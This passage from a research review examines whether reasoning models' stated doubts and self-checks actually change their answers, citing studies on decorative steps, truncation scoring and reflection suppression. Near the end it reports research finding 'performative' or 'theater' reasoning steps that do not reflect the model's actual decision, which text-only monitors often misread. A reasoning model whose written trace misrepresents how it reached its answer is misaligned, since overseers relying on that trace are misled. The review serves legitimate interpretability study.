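Among the steps a model explicitly corrected, 64% were right before the correction and 84% after, so the corrections more than halved the number of wrong steps, even counting any new errors they introduced. The corrected steps were also more likely to contribute to a right final answer, at 20% compared with 5% for the originals. This is the best evidence that reflection in current reasoning models repairs mistakes, and Kang and colleagues' test would miss nearly all of these repairs.

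By the same figures, nearly two thirds of the steps the models took back were right. Some of these may be valid steps on a path that the model abandoned, or parts of a proof by contradiction, where the model makes an assumption in order to refute it. The labels are also imperfect. The automatic labels for relations between steps had an F1 score of 0.65 against the hand-annotated chains, though it was 0.87 on a set of 30 that the researchers checked and edited. Another language model judged whether each step was right.

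Many mistakes need no repair. Lee and colleagues traced each wrong step forward through the graph and found that 79.6% had no connection to the final answer, usually because the model had abandoned that line of reasoning. Another 6.0% fed into a right answer anyway, and only 14.4% led to a wrong one. A model trained to retract every error would often be correcting steps that don't matter.

Steps that the model doubted were less likely to be right. On the mathematics and science problems, steps it commented on favourably were right 78.1% of the time, compared with 66.2% for steps it was unsure about and 45.6% for steps it rejected or doubted. A negative comment was therefore not reliable evidence of a mistake. The figures also don't show that the comments caused the model to change anything.

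Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, reached a less favourable conclusion about the checks a model makes while working on a problem. They used GPT-5 to classify the reflections of four reasoning models on four mathematics benchmarks as "rethinks", in which the model changes its approach, or "rechecks", in which it verifies an earlier result. About 85% to 95% of the rechecks only confirmed the earlier result.

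This is compatible with *ReasoningFlow*. If a model checks its steps 19 times and 5% to 15% of the checks find an error, it makes one to three corrections per problem, which could easily decide whether the first answer is right. This calculation is rough because the two studies used mostly different models. Long and colleagues also did not count rethinks, and abandoning a bad plan is a more important correction than fixing a sum.

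The redundant checks can still be removed. Long and colleagues kept a record of past rechecks and used it to interrupt new ones that resembled rechecks that had found no errors. This reduced token use by up to 20.3% and kept accuracy about the same.

### When later solutions are worse

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *FoE* ("Forest of Errors") that continuing after the first solution can do harm. They compared the first complete solution in a chain of thought with later ones, using five models on AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

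They report that later solutions fail to repair a wrong first one 75.4% to 82.8% of the time. These percentages understate the failure rate because they include cases in which a right answer became wrong, though they leave out cases in which both solutions were right. When only wrong first solutions are counted, later ones failed to repair 92% to 99% of them.

Their more surprising claim is that later solutions spoil right answers more often than they fix wrong ones, by a factor of roughly 2 to 24 in their data, depending on the model and benchmark. Kang and colleagues found that accuracy rose from first to final answer in 35 of their 40 combinations of model and benchmark, including all eight models on AIME 2025, whereas final answers would be clearly worse than first answers if such spoiling were typical. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model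 wrote 2,936 chains of thought on MATH problems, and only 3.4% of them reached the right answer and then ended on a wrong one.

Jiang and colleagues' ablation also counts against the claim. When they cut off later solutions and changed nothing else, accuracy moved by at most 0.2 points across 35 comparisons. Their method stops the model only when repeated samples of its answer agree, so it may have let the model continue in the cases that needed it. But if later solutions were ruining many right answers, removing them should have raised accuracy. Cutting them off did reduce token use, by 45% for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025. The evidence supports saying that later solutions add little, but not that they usually do harm.

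The work is more convincing on how mistakes spread. Jiang and colleagues had a language model link each error to the earlier error that led to it, forming trees that each start from one root mistake. When Qwen3-8B attempted AIME 2025 problems, its first solution contained an average of 6.9 trees with 7.1 errors in each. Later solutions averaged 8.1 trees with 8.4 errors in each.

They then corrected errors by hand and let the model continue. When they fixed a later error but left the one that had caused it, the uncorrected error led to another mistake within 15 decoding steps in 84% of cases. When they fixed the root error of a tree that had already begun to grow, the tree ended up with 58% fewer errors than without the fix.

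This matters for the design of spliced traces because the fix for a planted error usually comes on the very next line, before the error can affect anything else. The model then gets no practice in tracing a strange result back to a much earlier mistake. ASTRO's traces have an advantage here, because going back to the fork discards both the original mistake and everything that followed from it.

Jiang and colleagues also inserted prompts telling Qwen3-8B that it had made an error early in its reasoning. When the prompt came during the first solution, the model corrected the error in 67.1% of cases. In another 32.4%, it made a "fake correction", changing the wording but continuing to reason from the same mistake. When the prompt came during later solutions, fake corrections rose to 64.2% and refusals to 31.1%, while real corrections made up less than 5%. The errors all came from the first fifth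 of the text, so by the later solutions the model had written a great deal that depended on them.

*TuringSpace* (2026) describes similar behaviour on interactive visual puzzles. Its researchers traced failures to a wrong belief formed in the first few steps, such as a misreading of the screen. The model questioned this belief in its reasoning at least once in 89.4% of attempts but gave it up by the end in only 7.5%.

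Another experiment by Jiang and colleagues suggests that later solutions are less stable even when they end up right. They took correct solutions by Qwen3-8B, cut them off at various points and had the model write 100 new endings from each point. New endings to a first solution were wrong 0.7% of the time, compared with about 15% for a second solution and 22% for a third. But the model wrote a third solution for only some problems, and these may be harder. Comparing first and third solutions to the same problems would remove this doubt.

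### Reflections that only approve

If most reflections confirm what the model already has, it should be possible to remove many of them without lowering accuracy. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*. Self-affirmation reflections restate or approve earlier work, often when that work is already correct. A typical one begins with "Wait, let me double-check" and ends with "Yes, that's correct."

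The researchers used a language model to find self-affirming reflections in 500 solutions by a 1.5-billion-parameter model. On a hand-labelled sample from 20 problems, its labels were right 80.6% of the time. The first word of a self-affirming reflection tended to have a lower probability than the first word of other reflections. When the researchers restarted the 1.5-billion-parameter model from the point where a self-affirming reflection began, it often continued the solution instead of reflecting, whereas at other reflections it consistently checked its work.

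If a model generates expressions of doubt at their base rate, we would expect "Wait" to have a low probability. Liu and colleagues' measurements fit this account but don't rule out others. For instance, "Wait" might reflect a weak internal signal of an error that turns out not to exist.

They then blocked the word "wait" whenever its probability fell below a threshold. With the best threshold for each of five models, answers were 8.4% to 18.7% shorter, and average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose or fell by at most 0.7 points. Since they chose the thresholds after seeing these results, the savings on new problems might be somewhat smaller.

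Blocking more of these words lowered accuracy in some cases. When Liu and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.9, which also removes many instances of "wait" that the model generated with fairly high confidence, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 fell from 70.4% to 66.3% on AIME 2024. Its scores on MATH-500 and GSM8K did not fall.

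## Testing whether a stated doubt does any work

More than nine in ten reflections leave a model's candidate answer unchanged, but some of these may still be real checks. Suppose a model adds 9872 and 86380, gets 96252, writes "Wait, let me check that", and gets 96252 again. The check changed nothing because the first sum was right. It was a real check only if the model would have switched to the second sum had the first been wrong, such as 106252.

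The finished text can't show whether a stated doubt affects the answer, because it records only what happened when the sum was right. A tester has to alter or remove a step and see whether the answer changes, or at least the model's confidence in it.

### The True Thinking Score

In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) use this test to score each sentence in a chain of thought. They cut the chain off after that sentence, add "The final result is", and record the probability the model gives to $y^*$, the answer it reaches after its full chain of thought, whether or not that answer is correct.

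They record this probability under four conditions, with the sentence intact or altered and with the earlier steps intact or altered. To alter a step, they shift its numbers by 1, 2 or 3 and leave the wording alone. If the sentence they are scoring has no numbers, they delete it. The True Thinking Score of a step $s$ is

$$\text{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big|P(y^* \mid C, s) - P(y^* \mid C, s')\big| + \big|P(y^* \mid C', s) - P(y^* \mid C', s')\big|\Big)$$

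where $C$ is the problem and the earlier steps, $s'$ is the altered step, and $C'$ is the problem with altered earlier steps. The first difference shows whether the model needs the step when the work before it is sound. The second shows whether the step can lead the model to its answer when the earlier work is corrupt. The formula uses absolute values because a step that misleads the model still affects it.

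Suppose a model works out an answer and then recalculates it another way. Its confidence is 99% after the recalculation and 98% after an altered version if the earlier steps are intact, but 70% and 10% if those steps are corrupted. The score averages the two differences, (0.01 + 0.60)/2, or about 0.3. The model didn't need the recalculation but would have relied on it if the earlier work had been wrong, so the score can credit a redundant check.

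Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative when it has almost no effect on the answer. Their cutoff is a score of 0.005 or less, which means that altering the step changes the model's confidence by at most half a percentage point, averaged over the two comparisons.

The tests covered eleven open models with 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters. On MATH, the share of decorative steps was over 30% for Kimi-K2.6, the largest model, nearly 60% for Qwen3.6-35B, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. In a 7-billion-parameter model's solutions to AIME problems, only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3, and these influential steps were scattered among decorative ones.

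Most decorative steps were calculations, but some were checks. In one problem about cutting the corners off a 10-inch square, a model finds that each side of the resulting octagon is 4.14 inches long. It then writes "Wait", recalculates 10√2 − 10 to more decimal places, and gets 4.14 again. Every sentence of this check scored below 0.005. In another solution, a model simplifies an expression to cot *x* and then works through it again. Altering the second working changed the model's confidence by less than one hundred-billionth. Zhao and colleagues sort the low-scoring steps by type, so their results show that some checks are decorative but not what share.

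### What a low score can miss

Some real checks will score close to zero. For example, a model might substitute its solution into an equation, get 6 = 6, and move on. That line doesn't contain the answer, so it can't lead the model to the answer when the earlier steps are corrupted. When those steps are intact, the model is already confident in its answer, so the line can add little. The check therefore scores low even if the model would have started again after getting 6 = 7.

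The test also makes the model answer immediately. A model that reads an altered check ending in 6 = 7 might find the problem if it could keep writing, but the cue "The final result is" makes it answer first. The score therefore misses any effect that depends on what the model would have written next.

Ignoring an altered step can be a sign of good checking. In the cot *x* example, the alterations turned valid algebra into nonsense, which a careful reader would also have ignored. A high score shows that the model used a step, but the step may not have verified anything. For example, a sentence that just states the answer can score highly because the model copies it. Zhao and colleagues describe the score as approximate, and most of their evidence comes from mathematics.

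### Removing steps and forcing the model to use them

If low-scoring steps do little, a model should still reach the right answer without them. Zhao and colleagues removed steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's solutions to MATH problems and asked for the answer again. Accuracy largely held up when they removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps, but it fell quickly when they removed high-scoring ones.

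They also fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on 300 solutions pruned this way. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%, while its average length fell from 732 to 488 tokens. The paper reports this as a 66% reduction, but 488 is about 66% of 732, so the length fell by a third.

To study why models ignore some steps, Zhao and colleagues compared a model's internal activations at very high-scoring steps with those at steps scoring zero, and used the average difference as a steering pattern. They tested it on problems that the model answered correctly despite false numbers in an altered step, which it had been ignoring. Adding the pattern at the altered step made the model use those numbers. In a distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this made 55.0% of the answers wrong on one set of competition problems, compared with 4.0% for a random pattern.

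They then took cases where a correct check followed steps containing false numbers, but the model ignored the check and answered wrongly. Adding the pattern to the check recovered the right answer in about 51% of cases, an optimistic figure because it comes from the layer of the model where steering worked best. In the recovered cases, the check contained what the model needed, which fits Wu and colleagues' suggestion that a model can learn to check a step without learning to act on the result.

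### Taking away the words

Another approach stops the model from writing the words that usually express doubt, but leaves it free to check its work. In *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026) tried this with two distilled reasoning models. They either instructed the model to avoid a list of words such as "wait", "hmm" and "maybe", or blocked the words during generation. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly on its first attempt.

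| Model | Benchmark | No restriction | Told to avoid the words | Words blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 28.0 | 33.1 | 28.5 |
| 1.5B | MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 7.7 | 9.4 | 8.9 |
| 1.5B | AIME 2024 | 15.1 | 6.7 | 10.1 |
| 1.5B | GSM8K | 78.6 | 78.2 | 75.6 |
| 7B | BIG-Bench Hard | 63.7 | 61.6 | 66.0 |
| 7B | MMLU-Pro | 38.7 | 32.7 | 41.5 |
| 7B | AIME 2024 | 21.6 | 23.3 | 23.4 |
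| 7B | GSM8K | 91.2 | 87.7 | 89.5 |

Blocking the reflection words helped the larger model on three of the four benchmarks and hurt the smaller one on both sets of mathematics problems. Blocking ordinary words, such as "near" and "large", gave lower scores than blocking reflection words in every case, so the gains don't come from disrupting the text in general.

The experiment limited answers to 4,096 tokens, which is short for AIME, so some of the gains may come from shorter solutions that finished within the limit. The list also includes "I", "we", "let" and "using", so the experiment removes more than expressions of doubt.

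The model often still reflected when Yu and colleagues blocked the words. On GSM8K, almost none of the 7B model's reflective answers became unreflective, as classified by a language model. In one answer, the model writes that it must have misunderstood, rereads the problem, and changes 170 to 350. The instruction to avoid the words, by contrast, removed reflection from many GSM8K answers, but on MMLU-Pro it sometimes made "wait" more common.

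Training can also add and remove the word "wait" without any matching change in ability. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that hardly ever wrote "wait". After they fine-tuned it on 512 correct solutions whose sentences began with "Wait", it wrote the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of RL, it never wrote the word in about three million tokens, while its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. The fine-tuning solutions contained no failed attempts, so they were not spliced traces, but the model had clearly learned a word of doubt that it didn't need.

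### Whether changing course helps

Sometimes a model abandons its approach. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) looked for such shifts in more than a million chains of thought. They trained Qwen and Llama models with RL, mostly on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles, and had GPT-4o label the shifts.

Only about 6.3% of the chains contained a shift, and those chains usually did worse. On MATH problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was right 14.4% of the time with a shift and 32.7% without. The 7-billion-parameter version was right 28.2% of the time with a shift and 66.1% without. On crosswords, chains with a shift did better, at 20.1% right compared with 9.6%, but that advantage was no longer statistically clear after controlling for the clue.

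Models are more likely to change course when a problem is hard, which explains part of the gap. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared attempts at the same mathematics problem, the gap for the smaller Qwen model shrank from 18 points to about 8. The remaining gap shows that a change of course is poor evidence that the model has found the right answer. It doesn't show that changing course does harm, since a model may do so because its attempt is already failing.

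Prompting the model to reconsider worked better. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro asked it for a second answer, adding a sentence that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." Accuracy on MATH rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, and the gains were larger where the first answer had been uncertain.

But the second answer was about as likely to spoil a right answer as to fix a wrong one. It turned 50,574 wrong answers into right ones and 23,500 right answers into wrong ones, about 23% of each group. Accuracy rose because two thirds of the first answers were wrong. At the same rates, a model whose first answers were mostly right would have lost accuracy.

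### Signs of ritual reflection

Reflection is ritual when a model writes it whether or not anything is wrong. Four signs suggest this: the model expresses doubt at the same rate however often it makes errors, its reflection stays the same when someone alters the step being checked, it names no fault, and it repeats a step after rejecting it.

Kou and colleagues tested whether a model expresses doubt at the same rate whether or not the preceding steps contain an error. They gave it a series of correct steps, and separately the same steps with one arithmetic error, and counted how often it wrote "wait" within two sentences. Before RL, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 did so after 47.1% of the series with an error and 19.9% of the correct ones. After RL, the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%. The model's doubt depends on errors, but it also appears after correct steps.

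This is relevant to constructed training data because "wait" became common in Olmo 3 during midtraining, the stage that included deliberate mistakes written by a stronger model. But that stage also contained other reasoning text, and the test used only planted errors. Evidence from models trained on spliced traces is mixed. Wu and colleagues' Qwen model detected every planted multiplication error, though its false-alarm rate is unknown. Cai and colleagues' shuffled-trace model expressed doubt about one wrong result and then accepted another.

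Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found further evidence that DeepSeek-R1 does not express doubt at a steady rate. They used a probe to read the model's confidence from its activations. In answers where confidence stayed above 90% throughout, 2.0% of steps were backtracks, reconsiderations or sudden realizations, compared with 4.5% in other answers. These steps did not reliably occur near changes in confidence, though, so they may indicate a difficult question without marking when the model's belief changes.

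The evidence that altering a checked step makes no difference comes from other reasoning models, including those Zhao and colleagues tested. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) describes a visual version in which researchers swapped the image just as a model generated text saying it would look again, and the models failed to detect the change. A comparable test for spliced traces would score the checks of two models that differ only in whether their training data contained splices.

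Models trained on spliced traces do express doubt without naming a fault, but the training data often guarantees this, as ASTRO's fixed verdicts do. Even a bare backtrack token carried information in Yang and colleagues' Countdown model, so the lack of a named fault is weak evidence on its own that a doubt is empty. It is stronger evidence when the model could have named the fault. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model often found the first planted error when asked to locate it. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) analyses a solution in which a model of similar size wrote "Wait" 17 times. The twelfth "Wait" only reopened the problem statement and led to about 700 tokens of fruitless work.

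Models trained on constructed corrections, such as Wu and colleagues' and ASTRO's, can also repeat what they have rejected, but a model that does this may have detected the error and been unable to fix it. Its earlier text can also make it more likely to keep a wrong answer. When Guo and colleagues removed a model's earlier reasoning after it had noticed a conflict in a rebus puzzle, the model kept its wrong answer less often but found the right one only slightly more often.

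### Reading a trace for evidence of checking

A reader can check a trace for a named fault or a repeat of a rejected step, but these are the weaker signs of whether a stated doubt affected what followed. Testing for the stronger signs requires rerunning the model on altered text.

The word "wait" is therefore hard to interpret even when it is informative. Suppose 100 of 1,000 openings contain an error and a model doubts them at the rates Kou and colleagues measured in Olmo 3 after RL. It will write "wait" after about 74 faulty openings and 229 correct ones, so about three quarters of its doubts will be false alarms. The rates changed during training, so a reader can't assume that one version's rates apply to another. The absence of "wait" is also weak evidence that a model isn't checking, since Yu and colleagues' models kept checking without it.

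Close reading can distinguish a check that could have failed, such as recalculating a result or substituting it into an equation, from a remark like "Yes, that's correct." But it doesn't reliably show whether the model used the check. The octagon check was a proper recalculation, and the model made almost no use of it.

Other models have the same difficulty when they read traces. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used internal activations to find steps that a model wrote after its answer was apparently fixed. Replacing the text of these steps barely changed accuracy, while replacing other steps reduced it more. Three language models given only the text put 82% of the cases they inspected in a different category than the activations indicated.

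Someone who can edit the chain of thought can apply the truncation test to a particular check by cutting the text just before it and letting the model continue, once from the correct number and once from an altered one. This still tests only how the model responds to a planted error. A reader without that access who needs to know whether an answer is right should check it separately, which for a sum or a Countdown puzzle takes less effort than interpreting the trace.
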